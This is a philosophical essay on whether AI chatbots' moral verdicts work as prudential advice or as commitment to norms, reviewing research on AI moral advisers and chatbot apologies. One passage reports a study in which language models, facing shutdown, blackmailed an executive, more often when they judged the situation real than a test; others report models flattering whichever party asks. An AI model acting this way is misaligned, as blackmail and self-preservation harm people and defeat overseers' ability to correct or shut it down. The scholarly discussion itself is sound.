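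Therefore, even if moral judgments originated in self-interest, that wouldn't make them prudential advice. People like sugar because it supplied their ancestors with calories, but a child who asks for a biscuit isn't making a claim about calories. Tomasello's history, if true, wouldn't establish the participatory account either, because words can remain in use after the practices that gave rise to them end. The three theories are also difficult to test against one another because they explain many of the same facts, including why people resent and avoid cheats.

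Better evidence for the advice account might be that people often judge imprudence to be immoral. Many societies have treated gluttony, drunkenness and sloth as vices, though the glutton seems to harm mainly himself. If people condemn him because he harms himself, some moral judgments are prudential.

In "Moral Disciplining" (2023), Fitouchi, André and Baumard offer another explanation of why people condemn gluttony. Cooperation requires people to resist immediate temptations for the sake of later benefits. Many people believe that overindulgence weakens self-control, so they expect a glutton to have trouble resisting other temptations, such as adultery or theft. On this theory, they condemn gluttony because they fear what the glutton will do to others, and they could do so even if they were wrong about self-control. Other psychologists trace the same condemnation to disgust and a concern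 for purity, which would have little to do with cooperation or with the glutton's own good.

If Fitouchi and his colleagues are right, people should judge habits more harshly than accidents. That fits the responses of the undergraduates who thought touching a hot plate was silly, not mean, since a burnt hand doesn't suggest that someone will cheat. A club treasurer who bets her own savings on a horse takes nothing from the club, but if she does it every Saturday, the members may start to worry that she will.

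## AI moral statements read as advice

Suppose the treasurer has nobody to confide in, so she describes her situation to a chatbot and asks whether it would be wrong to take the £500. If moral judgments are advice about what serves the agent, the chatbot needs only two things to give a good answer. It has to be reliable about how such schemes turn out, and it has to know enough about her to predict how this one would turn out for her. It doesn't need a conscience, any more than a doctor needs to have had the patient's illness. She can trust it as she trusts her doctor, because of its record and what it knows about her case. (She should also apply Hobbes's rule that a counsellor must have no conflicting interests, which in this case means asking about the company that sells the chatbot.)

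A machine might advise someone better than a friend could. Giubilini and Savulescu proposed an "artificial moral advisor" in 2018, and Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) set out the reasons for wanting one in *Rage against the authority machines*. People can't take in all the information that bears on a moral decision, their biases distort what they do take in, and they often fail to do what they have decided to do. Someone may give to a charity in her own country because its cause moves her, though the money would do more good elsewhere. Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor would gather the relevant facts, alert the user to her biases and warn her when she was about to miss a target she had set herself. It resembles the fully informed Lonnie, who would steer the actual Lonnie away from the milk, but engineers might be able to build this advisor.

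### The treasurer's settings

A chatbot that considered only the treasurer's interests, like a friend who cared about nothing else, would tell her to take the money once discovery was unlikely enough. A capable one would suggest waiting until the auditors had gone, even if she hadn't thought of that herself. Better information and more accurate predictions wouldn't solve the problem, because they would only make the chatbot better at identifying which thefts would benefit her.

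If a chatbot advised the treasurer on how to achieve her aims, its answer would depend on what they were. In a design that Savulescu and Hannah Maslen proposed in 2015, the user ranks her own values and the system bases its advice on that ranking. If the treasurer ranks the club's welfare first, the system will advise her against the theft even when she is sure to get away with it, but it may not if she ranks her own comfort first. She could also change the ranking when she needs the money.

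A system that inferred the treasurer's values from her conduct would be harder to cheat. Giubilini and colleagues proposed something like this in 2024, a language model that serves as a "digital ethical twin" by learning from the user's views and past decisions. They wanted it to prompt reflection rather than issue verdicts. But if the treasurer has stolen from the petty cash for years, her twin may well infer that she finds this acceptable. Landes and colleagues object that advisers that start from the user's own values work only for people whose values are already right.

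To tell the treasurer that the theft is wrong whatever her aims or her chances of being caught, a system needs a standard that didn't come from her. In Giubilini and Savulescu's design, that standard would be a set of principles chosen by moral experts to act as filters. Among the options that passed, the system would look for the one that best served the user's values. If one filter ruled out taking money entrusted to you, the system would reject the theft before considering the auditors. A designer could also follow Smith and have the system estimate what everyone would want if fully rational, or follow Finlay and have it judge the theft against the good of the club.

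Each of these additions would make the answer stable, but the system would no longer be telling the treasurer what is good for her or what she wants. Some facts about her would still matter, such as whether the club owes her £500, but most of what makes a personal adviser valuable would have no bearing on whether the theft was wrong. The answer could still be useful as a detached statement, like the Catholic's answer about the lamp. But it would be only as good as the experts' choice of filters, and her doctor's knowledge of medicine doesn't help in judging that choice.

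### Deferring about right and wrong

Moral deference means adopting a moral view because someone else holds it, without seeing the reasons for oneself. People defer constantly on other subjects. A patient can take a pill because her doctor recommends it, without knowing how it works, and nobody thinks less of her. Giving up meat solely because a philosopher friend says that eating it is wrong seems odder, which is puzzling if the friend is reliably right. This oddness is also awkward for the advice account, which implies that moral deference should be as ordinary as taking the pill.

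The title of Robert Howell's 2014 paper on the puzzle refers to "Google Morals", an imaginary service that answers moral questions as a search engine answers factual ones. According to Landes and colleagues, Howell argues that a person who follows moral testimony may do what a virtuous person would do, but doesn't develop the virtue herself. The new vegan, for example, behaves well without appreciating what was wrong with her behaviour before.

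Alison Hills explains the puzzle by distinguishing knowledge from understanding. Someone can memorise many facts about the fall of Constantinople without understanding how they fit together, and nobody else can understand it for him. Hills thinks morality is similar. A child may learn from an authority that she shouldn't steal from a friend, but if she doesn't understand why, she can't justify herself to others or work out what to do in a slightly different case. The treasurer who defers to a chatbot about the £500 might not know what to do when the club's printer supplier offers her a free holiday.

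Iskra Fileva offers a more social explanation. She holds that people have a duty to their community to use their own moral judgment, because the community's moral self-government depends on everyone's efforts and anyone who merely defers is free-riding. She also thinks the community is more likely to reach the truth if its members question their priests, parents and philosophers. Her explanation fits the participatory account, since it is hard to see why the treasurer would owe it to her neighbours to think for herself about what is good for her.

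Hills's explanation is easier for an advice theorist to accept, because understanding helps in prudential matters too. A patient who understands her illness copes better when her doctor is away. The contrast with prudence is also less sharp than the pill example suggests. A man who married someone solely because an app predicted she would make him happy would seem at least as odd as the new vegan, though his question was about his own good. People may be wary of deferring on any decision that depends on what matters to them, moral or not. If so, the oddness of moral deference is only weak evidence that moral judgments aren't advice.

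### A father, a mortgage and an engine

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, uses three cases to argue that moral problems differ in kind from the problems people hand over to experts.

In the first case, Adam's father Zack is in a coma after a car accident. Zack is a moral philosopher who has argued throughout his career that people should do what is best for the greatest number, though in practice he has often favoured his own family. He has left no instructions, so Adam, his only child, must decide. If the doctors stop treatment, Zack will most likely die and his organs could save three people. If they do everything they can, he will most likely live for another ten years with a reduced quality of life. Adam loves him and doesn't know what to do. A friend tells him about an app that gives the advice a panel of experts would give. Its developers trained it on ethics journals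 and interviews with professional ethicists. Adam consults it, does what it suggests and sleeps soundly.

In the second case, Brian wants to know what it would cost to pay off a mortgage. He struggles with compound interest, so he uses an app recommended by an accountant friend and plans his loan around the result. In the third, Charles's car is making a funny noise and sometimes won't start. A friend who loves cars sends him to a garage she has found reliable. An engineer there diagnoses the fault, and Charles follows the advice without further thought.

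Brian and Charles have behaved sensibly. If the advice turns out to be wrong, they can tell themselves that they made the best choice they could with the information they had. Sparrow thinks that Adam has been shallow and foolish, and that he can't console himself in the same way. If Adam later thinks his decision was wrong, he will feel remorse for what he did, not for the app's deliberations. Sparrow follows the philosopher Raimond Gaita in concluding that a moral problem belongs to a particular person, so nobody else can make Adam's decision for him, although anyone competent could do Brian's calculations.

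These cases raise a problem for the advice account. If Adam were asking what would serve him best, his question would resemble the other two, and a sufficiently well-informed app could answer it. That answer might depend on how much he would grieve and how much he stood to inherit, and few people would think it settled what he should do about his father. The aims version does better, because Adam has good reason to distrust an app that has information about what a panel of ethicists would say but none about what he and his father cared about.

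Sparrow doesn't make much of another difference between the cases, which is that Charles will soon find out whether his car starts and Brian can have another accountant check the sums, but Adam will never get a result that shows whether the app was right. Some of the unease about his trust in the app may come from this and not from the personal nature of moral problems. The mechanic is also a human being, so the contrast between Adam and Charles isn't between trusting machines and trusting people. If Adam had called the panel of ethicists and done what they said without thinking, he would have been just as shallow.

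Sparrow's objection to machines in particular concerns moral authority. Two people can utter the same sentence about grief or betrayal, and listeners rightly take one seriously and ignore the other. In Sparrow's view, the difference lies in whether speakers stand behind their words, which depends on the lives they have led and on whether they speak in the knowledge that others may hold them responsible. Listeners judge this partly from faces and voices. He remarks that a thought which is profound when a moral exemplar expresses it can be banal on a tea towel. Machines have no such lives and no suitably expressive faces, so there is no telling a wise machine from a foolish one, and he concludes that neither word applies to them. At most, a machine can advise Adam in the way a book can. (Whether an AI system could ever be answerable for its words matters more if moral judgments express commitment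 to a norm.)

An advice theorist can accept much of this and reply that it shows a limit on deference, not on advice. Sparrow agrees that it can be right to seek moral advice, and that doing so sometimes shows that a person takes the matter seriously. Adam might ask what his father's life would be like if he survived, or learn a way of thinking about the decision that hadn't occurred to him. Sparrow grants that advice of this kind has the same value whoever gives it, though he thinks it often fails to move people. The best advice, he says, comes from someone who has faced a similar choice. That is plausible for Adam, who might learn more from a woman who once had to decide about her own father. It is less plausible for the treasurer, who can see that "It's money that other people trusted you to look after" is a good reason to leave the £500 alone, whether or not it comes from someone who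 has faced a similar choice.

### Advisers that ask questions

Landes and colleagues build a similar distinction into the design of artificial advisers. Suppose two people are deciding whether to go for a walk, and one notices that it has started to rain. He can tell the other, who takes his word for it, or he can point at the window so that she sees for herself. Landes and colleagues call the first way of learning deference and the second inspiration. An "authority machine" would issue directives for users to follow, while an "inspiration machine" would help them make up their own minds.

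A speaker can inspire someone without being sincere or even knowing what he is talking about. In another of their examples, a biologist's colleague likes to joke that she has messed up the statistics in her latest paper. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake. The joke prompted her to look, but her knowledge of the mistake rests on her own checking. If a chatbot's output can work in the same way, it doesn't matter for this purpose whether anyone vouches for it.

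Landes and colleagues prefer a "Socratic" adviser, which Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed in 2020. It has no fixed set of values. It supplies relevant facts, points out vague concepts, contradictions and biases, and suggests how to put a decision into practice. It often asks questions, such as why the user holds a view or whether the reason she gave is her best one. But asking questions doesn't guarantee that it leaves the decision to her. "Are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" can be a directive, and a flat assertion can make a user think if she treats it as something to argue with. The designers also have to make users take the system seriously enough to think about its output, but not so seriously that they simply obey.

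Landes and colleagues want this because they think deference could erode people's moral skills, much as constant use of satellite navigation weakens their sense of direction. The worry is reasonable, but the evidence about navigation doesn't show how quickly moral skills fade, or whether a chatbot's questions would preserve them. They also judge advisers by whether users acquire better motives, and explicitly not by whether users do the right thing. The club's members might weigh these differently, because the club keeps its £500 if the treasurer obeys an authority machine and leaves the money alone, even though her character may be no better.

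A Socratic adviser would help a treasurer who cares about the club and has been making excuses to herself, but it would have less to offer a callous one. When questioned, she says that she wants the money because she would enjoy spending it, and that the members don't matter to her. As Foot would point out, these answers are consistent, so an adviser that looks for contradictions may find nothing to correct.

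### How people respond to AI advice

People often rate AI moral advice highly. Danica Dillion and colleagues compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's New York Times Magazine column, "The Ethicist". According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, 900 evaluators recruited online rated the model's advice as "more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct" than Appiah's. The study was later published in *Scientific Reports* (2025). An earlier working paper from a team including Christian Terwiesch of the Wharton School tested GPT-4 on dilemmas new to the model. Students, ethics experts and 100 online evaluators found no significant difference in value between its advice and Appiah's.

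These studies measure how good the advice seems to people who don't have to live with it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that someone reading quickly might have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah had thought about long and earnestly. Terwiesch conceded that it is hard to separate the quality of a model's moral advice from its skill at persuasion. Patients' ratings of their doctors have the same weakness, but researchers can also check whether the patients recover.

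Wolff (2026), in *What Should (A)I Do?*, tested whether people act on such advice. In the first of four studies, 1,168 participants, mostly students and mostly women, chose between two options in each of nine dilemmas. Some participants received no advice. The rest read a few sentences that recommended one option and gave a reason, which Wolff attributed to either an AI system or a moral expert. ChatGPT had written all the advice, and the text was the same under both labels. Some of the advice was utilitarian, favouring the best overall outcome, and some was deontological, favouring the option that followed a moral rule.

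Deontological advice raised the odds of a deontological choice by 75% when Wolff labelled it as AI advice and by 78% when he labelled it as human advice. Utilitarian advice had no detectable effect under either label. Two of the eight dilemmas in the final analysis were deliberately non-moral, including a choice between a train and a bus, and it is unclear what would count as deontological advice in such a choice.

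The second study gave 754 participants everyday dilemmas in which they could either help someone else or suit themselves. This time the human advice was presented as the majority view in a survey. Wolff's estimates imply that a typical participant facing a typical dilemma would make the selfish choice about 37% of the time without advice. The table shows how advice changed that rate.

| Advice | Labelled as AI | Labelled as human |
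|---|---|---|
| To help the other person | 31% | 27% |
| To suit oneself | 50% | 47% |

The label made little difference overall, but participants followed advice to help strangers more readily when they thought it came from people. Receiving advice had no detectable effect on how responsible participants felt for their choices, which fits Sparrow's view that people can't hand a moral decision to someone else.

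In the third study, participants saw AI and human advice side by side. When the two conflicted, participants based their choices on what the advice recommended and how helpful it seemed, not on who had given it. In the fourth, participants decided before receiving advice, and many changed their minds when the advice opposed their choice. Wolff concludes that people use moral advice from either source as a shortcut to save effort.

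The effects were real but modest. In the first study, participants' choices matched the advice about 55% of the time under the AI label and 54% under the human one. Since Wolff randomised which option the advice favoured, people who ignored it would have matched it about half the time. We would expect a 55% match if the advice had determined one decision in ten.

When a study's advice comes with a reason, deference is also hard to tell from inspiration, because participants may have found the reason convincing. Sebastian Krügel and colleagues, whose earlier experiments Wolff reviews, found that ChatGPT's advice swayed people whether or not it included a justification, and that people underestimated how much it had swayed them. These results look more like deference. Wolff also cites experiments by Margarita Leib and colleagues in which advice to be dishonest increased cheating as much when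 it came from an algorithm as when it came from a person, even when participants knew the source. So if a chatbot told the treasurer to take the money, its advice might well be decisive.

If people thought moral advice was worthless unless the adviser had lived a life, the AI label should have weakened the advice far more than it did. But Wolff's advisers made cautious recommendations and didn't tell anyone that the other option was wrong, so the results show how people receive AI advice but not how they would receive blame from an AI system.

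### Why matching human verdicts isn't enough

Comparing a moral adviser to a doctor requires evidence that the adviser is reliable. If "wrong" meant "bad for you", researchers could test a moral adviser as they test a medicine, by giving it to some people and not others and comparing how their lives go. Instead, most studies have compared language models' moral judgments with a reference standard, such as the verdicts of crowd workers or experts. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, found that 52 of the 69 papers they surveyed on the moral competence of language models, dating from 2020 to 2025, did this.

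A high score on such a test can mislead, partly because the verdicts themselves may be wrong. In the reformer's town, a model that matched the neighbours' verdicts perfectly would have rated slavery as acceptable. Snoswell and colleagues add that reasonable people disagree about most moral problems above a certain level of complexity, so there is often no single right answer to match. Combining many people's verdicts doesn't help much, because different methods give different results, and the combined verdicts can contradict one another even if each person is consistent.

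Nearly all the test cases also describe a situation in a few sentences that already pick out what matters morally. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and grading it on the last 1%. For example, a test question might be "Is it wrong for a treasurer to take £500 from her club?" A real treasurer might instead upload a year of accounts and ask how to make a £500 transfer look like routine spending. To advise her well, a system would have to notice that there was a moral question, and perhaps ask whose money it was. Only one of the 69 papers required models to pick out the moral features from a raw stream of information, and only three tested whether a model could recognize that it needed more information. Sixty-six of the papers also used fixed sets of cases, which may be in newer models' training data.

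Finally, a model can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. A roadmap for evaluating moral competence, published in *Nature* in 2026, centers on the distinction between models that merely produce appropriate moral answers and models that produce them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. A model that is right for a bad reason has the same shortcoming as Hills's child, who knows that stealing from a friend is wrong but not why, and in both the shortcoming shows when the next case is different.

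Snoswell and colleagues would rather test whether a model is reasonable. Its verdicts should fall within an acceptable range, it should be able to justify them and judge similar cases consistently, and its mistakes should be understandable. About half the papers in their survey asked models for justifications, but none investigated whether the justification a model gave had actually produced its verdict. The treasurer can judge whether "the members trusted you with it" is a good reason, but she can't assume the same reason will shape the chatbot's answer when she asks about the free holiday.

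## AI moral statements read as commitment to a norm

If the treasurer asks a chatbot whether it would be wrong to take the £500, it may well answer, "That would be wrong." On the participatory account, a friend who wrote those words would be holding her to a norm that he accepts himself. Chatbots readily criticise breaches of norms, but accepting a norm also involves following it, standing by the verdict under pressure, and being able to answer to other people for what one has said and done. It is harder to say whether a chatbot meets these conditions.

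A person who condemns theft usually doesn't steal, still condemns theft the next day, and is embarrassed if caught stealing, so listeners seldom check for each of these tendencies separately. But a language model trained on millions of sentences in which people condemn theft may learn to produce such sentences without acquiring the other tendencies.

### Conduct that follows the norm

A chatbot can't take £500 for itself, but it can help someone else take the money, for instance by drafting an invoice for work that nobody did. And a club that gave an AI system access to its bank account would have to worry about the system misusing the money, just as it would with a treasurer.

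In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested 16 language models as email assistants at fictional companies. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of trials. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then sent the threat anyway.

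This doesn't prove that those models had no norm against blackmail. Gibbard thought that Milgram's volunteers accepted a norm against hurting people even while they obeyed the experimenter. A more damaging result came when the researchers had Claude Opus 4 write down whether it was in a test or a real situation. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the trials where it wrote "real" and 6.5% of those where it wrote "test". People who behave well only when they think someone is checking are afraid of being caught and don't accept the norm. The trials may have differed in other ways, though, and the researchers had designed the scenario to leave few alternatives. These were also models from the first half of 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

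Good conduct wouldn't establish that an AI is committed to a norm either. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, points out that self-driving cars avoid running people over because programmers gave them rules, and that this isn't evidence of moral intentions. Similarly, a banking system can block every unauthorised transfer without accepting a norm against theft.

### Holding a verdict under pressure

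If the friend had called the theft wrong when the treasurer asked "Should I take it?" and fine when she asked "Should I leave it?", she would conclude that he hadn't been listening. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder looked for this kind of inconsistency in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025). One of their studies varied the wording of moral dilemmas so that "yes" sometimes meant acting and sometimes holding back. Unlike the 474 human participants, most of the models leaned towards answering "no", so their advice flipped with the wording. The researchers compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training probably caused the bias.

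Myra Cheng and colleagues tested a more social kind of pressure in *ELEPHANT* (2025). They described moral conflicts to 11 models from one party's side or the other's. In 48% of cases, whichever party was asking got the answer that they were not in the wrong. For example, a treasurer who wrote that she had borrowed £500 from a club that took her for granted might get that answer, and so might the member who wrote to complain about her.

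On the participatory account, siding with whoever is present is worse than an ordinary mistake, because a speaker who does this isn't holding anybody to a norm. Human friends also take sides, but people tend to see this as kindness and don't treat the friend's verdict as a judgment.

Other research suggests that a model's moral verdicts may not express a single point of view. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (Monti, 2026) reviews studies in which the values that models express vary erratically with the context and language of the question. One group of researchers proposed in 2023 that a model is less like an individual with values than like a superposition of cultural perspectives, any of which a prompt can bring out. If they are right, a model may contain many moral perspectives without being committed to any of them, much as a library does.

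Someone committed to a norm can still change their mind, however. If the treasurer shows that the club has owed her £500 since the spring, the friend ought to reconsider, and a system that repeated its verdict anyway would only be rigid. A good test would therefore give a model a relevant new fact in one conversation and mere insistence from the user in another, and check whether only the fact changed its verdict. Neither Cheung's team nor Cheng's ran that comparison. Many verdicts in their studies changed for bad reasons, which is evidence against commitment, but a model that passed both parts of the test might still be following a fixed rule.

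### Being answerable to others

If someone tells a friend that the bank is open on Sundays, he is responsible to her for the claim being true, and she can complain to him if she finds the doors locked. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that statements, promises and orders normally create commitments like this one, from one particular person to another. Chatbots produce sentences of all these types, so users look for someone to hold to the commitments, but Löhr thinks they often find nobody.

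His main example is an imaginary household assistant, Alexa 2.0, that keeps learning from its owner. She tells it to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find no fault and remind her that, according to the manual, the device needs time to learn. The engineers didn't control what it did and couldn't have predicted it. The device is the obvious thing to blame, but it doesn't seem capable of owing her anything.

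Löhr concludes that people must either deny that chatbots really say anything, which would leave no words for what chatbots do, or broaden the notion of responsibility so that some chatbots can bear it. He prefers the second option.

The example depends a good deal on the manual. A restaurant still apologises when a trainee waiter drops the soup, and a company that sells a device knowing it will make mistakes could also apologise. People could still discuss what chatbots say even if chatbots didn't really speak, just as they discuss what Hamlet promised without trying to hold anyone to it. But Löhr is right that "That would be wrong" invites replies such as "Why?" and "What about you?", and that someone has to be able to answer them.

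This problem is worse for moral statements than for statements about banks. If the answer about the bank was false, normally only the person who asked would have a complaint. But if the friend who condemned the theft had kept the raffle money himself, any member of the club could bring it up. No one can make that objection to a chatbot, because it was never in a position to keep the money.

It is also unclear what a chatbot could lose by saying something false. Löhr quotes Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, who consider the idea that people keep one another honest by placing less trust in those who say false things. This works because losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Users can also come to trust a chatbot less, but Butlin and Viebahn argue that nothing can be bad for a system with no interests. Sparrow's view that machines can't stand behind their words rests on a similar idea.

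Almotahari (2025) argues in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* that present chatbots can't be cooperative speakers, make genuine assertions or give anyone their word. A cooperative speaker respects his listener by taking her purposes into account and trying to get things right for her. She owes him respect in return, and would be "mooching" if she accepted his and gave none back. If chatbots had this attitude towards their users, the users would therefore owe them respect, and Almotahari denies that they do.

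This argument will convince only people who are already sure that users owe chatbots nothing. Someone who believed that a chatbot did take her purposes into account could reason in the other direction and conclude that she owed it something. But Almotahari takes his notion of respect from Darwall, who holds that moral demands are reciprocal too. If the treasurer can't make moral demands of the chatbot, it is doubtful that the chatbot makes one of her when it says "That would be wrong", though she may still learn something from the statement.

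### Saying sorry

Anyone who accepts a norm will sometimes have to apologise for breaking it. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) begins with examples of chatbots apologising, or seeming to. In October 2024, a user told Microsoft's Copilot that a recent wrong answer had cost them $130. Copilot expressed great regret, said that the user's trust was important, offered to help make things right and asked what the question had been about.

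Magnus and colleagues compare such replies with an ideal that the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology. It has twelve features, including that the person apologising accepts responsibility, identifies the principle they broke, shares the victim's commitment to that principle and commits to reform. A bank's recorded message to waiting callers, "We apologize for the delay", has hardly any of these features. Magnus and colleagues call it a rote apology and argue that a chatbot's apologies are at most rote, even when they are longer and more personal. In their view, chatbots lack the beliefs and intentions that an apology requires, and they can't make plans or build lasting relationships. If a chatbot did better after apologising, that wouldn't mean the apology had expressed a decision to improve.

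Their most telling observation, which doesn't depend on any theory of belief, is that chatbots tend to apologise to anyone who complains, whether or not the complaint has any basis. A speaker can treat criticism under a norm as fair only if it can also treat some criticism as unfair. For example, if the treasurer accused her friend of keeping raffle money that he had never touched, he would tell her that the accusation was false.

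The examples come from 2023 and 2024. Magnus and colleagues allow that better systems might refuse to apologise when they had done nothing wrong, express more regret for worse mistakes and give credible signs of how they would behave in future. They doubt that even these systems could share a commitment to the principles involved. But that doubt would be about what the systems lacked internally, since they would behave much like people who did share the commitment.

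They also consider whether users could simply pretend. A stargazer can use Orion's belt to navigate the sky without believing in Orion, and a user can likewise learn about the world by treating a chatbot's output as testimony. Pretending that an apology is sincere is less useful, because it mostly produces fictions about the chatbot. "That would be wrong" falls in between. If the treasurer imagines that a wise person wrote it, she may start thinking about the real members who trusted her, but she learns nothing by imagining that someone is indignant with her, because there may be no such person.

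### Whether commitment takes a mind

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, thinks that better behaviour wouldn't be enough, at least in systems that work as today's language models do. His argument can be shortened as follows:

1. Only an agent that can bear commitments can be morally responsible.
2. To bear commitments, an agent must have thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, and must be able to take its actions as its own.
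3. Language models have no such thoughts and can't take their actions as their own.
4. So language models can't be morally responsible.

Keshet explains line 2 with a thermometer. A reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and a thermometer that gives a wrong reading is faulty but hasn't made a mistake. Someone who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard has made a mistake, because the thought means something to her. Keshet argues that language models are like the thermometer. A model calculates how probable each possible next piece of text is, and a sampling procedure picks one, often partly at random. The same question can therefore get different answers, but Keshet argues that this isn't choice, because an act is free when the agent owns it, and an unpredictable act may have no owner. He imagines a model that generates the claim that people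 ought to keep their promises in one conversation and a justification for breaking them in another, but can't reconcile the two or treat either as binding.

Keshet is right that randomness isn't choice. But a description at this level would leave commitment out of anything. An account of the friend's neurons wouldn't include his honesty, and Keshet allows that thoughts with meaning of their own may have a physical basis. He therefore has to explain what brains do that models don't. He suggests, among other things, that a model trained only on text can connect words only with other words, never with the things they stand for. This is less true of models that also process images and sound. Keshet cites evidence that these still rely too heavily on text, but that is a matter of degree, and engineers are trying to change it. His example about promises only illustrates his view, and many people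 would do no better.

For Lu, a system would have ethics of its own if it could work out which moral principles to follow, intend to act on them, and revise them when it found them inconsistent. These conditions don't include consciousness. Lu compares two machines that beat champions at board games. When Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, observers attributed its success to massive calculation and human-designed rules. AlphaGo later played Go in ways that professionals studied and copied, and people began to credit it with insight. In Lu's view, people would have similar grounds for crediting a system with its own ethics if principles it had developed explained its behaviour better than its training did. The system might still not be morally responsible, since that may require consciousness.

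Lu argues that current models fail all three conditions because their principles come from designers and from the people whose ratings shaped their answers. On the participatory account, though, a norm's origin shouldn't matter. The friend learned from his parents that money entrusted to you isn't yours to spend, and they were pleased when he got it right. Communities pass on their norms this way, so a system could in principle share a norm that its makers had taught it. The requirement that a system be able to revise its principles is more relevant, because someone who could never reconsider what his parents taught him would only be repeating it.

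In *Machines and Moral Judgment*, Sparks describes reconsidering as a way of questioning one's own motives. Whatever a person wants to do, she can ask whether it would be right, and her answer can change what she does. Sparks argues that an AI system that learns by maximising a fixed reward can't question the reward in this way. Training a system to predict people's moral verdicts wouldn't give it this ability either, and would risk locking in the opinions of imperfect people at one time and place. Even a system that knew exactly what people wanted should be able to ask whether it was right to give it to them. Sparks sees no reason to think that such a machine is impossible, but doesn't claim to know how to build one.

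People may have less of this distance than Sparks suggests. The treasurer can question her wish for the money, but she does it by drawing on something else she cares about, such as her loyalty to the members. She can't step back from everything at once. If that is enough distance for her, a model that used one trained tendency to correct another would be doing something similar. We would still need evidence that the correction was more than a second habit overriding the first.

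Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, is more hopeful than any of them. He argues that artificial systems could do something like social-contract reasoning if they could weigh benefits and harms, make commitments and regulate their behaviour accordingly. People could then negotiate terms with them that both sides would keep to. Guilt and loyalty help humans live by norms, but Railton doesn't think they are essential, because governments, universities and trade unions have no unified consciousness or feelings, yet they make agreements, carry them out and check that others do the same. He also thinks artificial agents may need to be able to refuse commands, and notes that three- and four-year-olds question rules they think are harmful or unfair.

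The comparison with institutions supports Railton against Keshet, because people hold a university to its promises without asking whether its thoughts mean anything to it. But a university that breaks a promise can lose money, students and its reputation, and its staff can feel ashamed of it. An AI system would need something else to make its commitments credible. Railton was also writing before today's chatbots, and he describes what a system would have to be able to do, not what any existing system does.

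Jürgen Habermas held that someone who speaks in earnest claims that his statement is true, that it is right by norms he shares with his listeners, and that he means it. In Habermas's view, the speaker must also be ready to defend these claims with reasons. Monti argues that chatbots can't make such claims because they have no direct experience of the world, no social life in common with their users and no inner states to be sincere about. Monti also argues that chatbots can't revise the rules that developers impose on them. If a developer bans certain words, the chatbot can't use them, contest the ban or change it.

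A chatbot could at least produce an argument against the ban, but only the developer could lift it. Many junior employees can likewise object to a rule but not change it, and nobody doubts that they can make moral judgments. Monti's point about a shared social life is harder to answer. Sellars, who didn't limit "us" to humans, would have wanted to know whether a chatbot could think about what any of us shall do.

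### Reporting other people's norms

A chatbot's verdict may be useful even if it expresses no commitment. Raz's Catholic friend and Harman's non-believing adviser both say what a norm requires without accepting it. An AI system might similarly make detached statements about human norms in general, and one research project built a system that comes close to doing this.

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, trained a language model called Delphi to predict the moral judgments of people in the United States, using 1.7 million judgments, mostly from educated white crowdworkers. Delphi outputs "it's wrong" for "killing a bear" and "killing a bear to please a child", but "it's okay" for "killing a bear to save a child". On examples held out from training, its answers matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time, compared with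 79.5% for OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4. Jiang and colleagues released the collection of judgments without necessarily endorsing them.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) examined an earlier version of the project in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* and argued that Delphi does more than describe what people think. A survey would report that most respondents object to killing bears, whereas Delphi outputs the judgment that killing a bear is wrong. Talat and colleagues argued that giving a moral verdict on whatever someone types in is normative, regardless of what the designers intended.

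The Catholic suggests a partial reply, since his bare "No, you shouldn't" didn't commit him to Sabbath law. But both friends knew whose law he was explaining. Delphi's verdicts don't identify a community, so a user can't tell that "it's wrong" reflects the opinions of crowdworkers in one country. She may take the verdicts as simply true and criticise people on that basis. So Talat and colleagues are right that Delphi can reinforce norms, but it could do that without being committed to any. They themselves say that it lacks the agency to be responsible for its verdicts, which they find dangerous because it closes off debate.

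They also question what Delphi could learn, since at best its answers would resemble those from a poll of the same population at the same time. But people change their moral views by arguing, and an average of their current views can't replace that argument.

Delphi also mixes morality with prudence. Talat and colleagues report that its output was "It's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, and "you shouldn't" both for drinking coffee while pregnant, a question of health, and for drinking coffee as a Mormon, a question of religious rules. Jiang and colleagues deliberately included a wide range of judgments because some psychologists doubt that a coherent line separates moral rules from social conventions, but that doubt doesn't extend to allergies. A system that reports human norms should also distinguish silly acts from mean ones, as Dahl and Schmidt's undergraduates did.

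### Speaking for the company

The treasurer could also take "That would be wrong" as a commitment by the company that built the chatbot, which can keep or break promises and has a reputation to lose. Löhr quotes several philosophers with similar views. Philip Nickel thinks that responsibility for artificial speech lies with people or companies, or with nobody, and that it would be absurd to hold a computer accountable for a promise. Green and Michel say that such systems perform "proxy speech acts" on behalf of the engineers who designed them.

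Löhr accepts this for simple transactions. If someone orders chocolate through Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes her an apology. But he rejects it for most conversation with more advanced systems, because the company didn't choose the particular sentences and couldn't have predicted them. If the assistant says the sun is shining and it isn't, he thinks holding Amazon responsible would be inappropriate.

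An AI's moral verdicts fall between the chocolate and weather examples. No engineer has considered the case of the treasurer's £500, but developers do decide in general how their systems should talk about right and wrong. They can answer for that policy even if they never saw the particular sentence a system produced.

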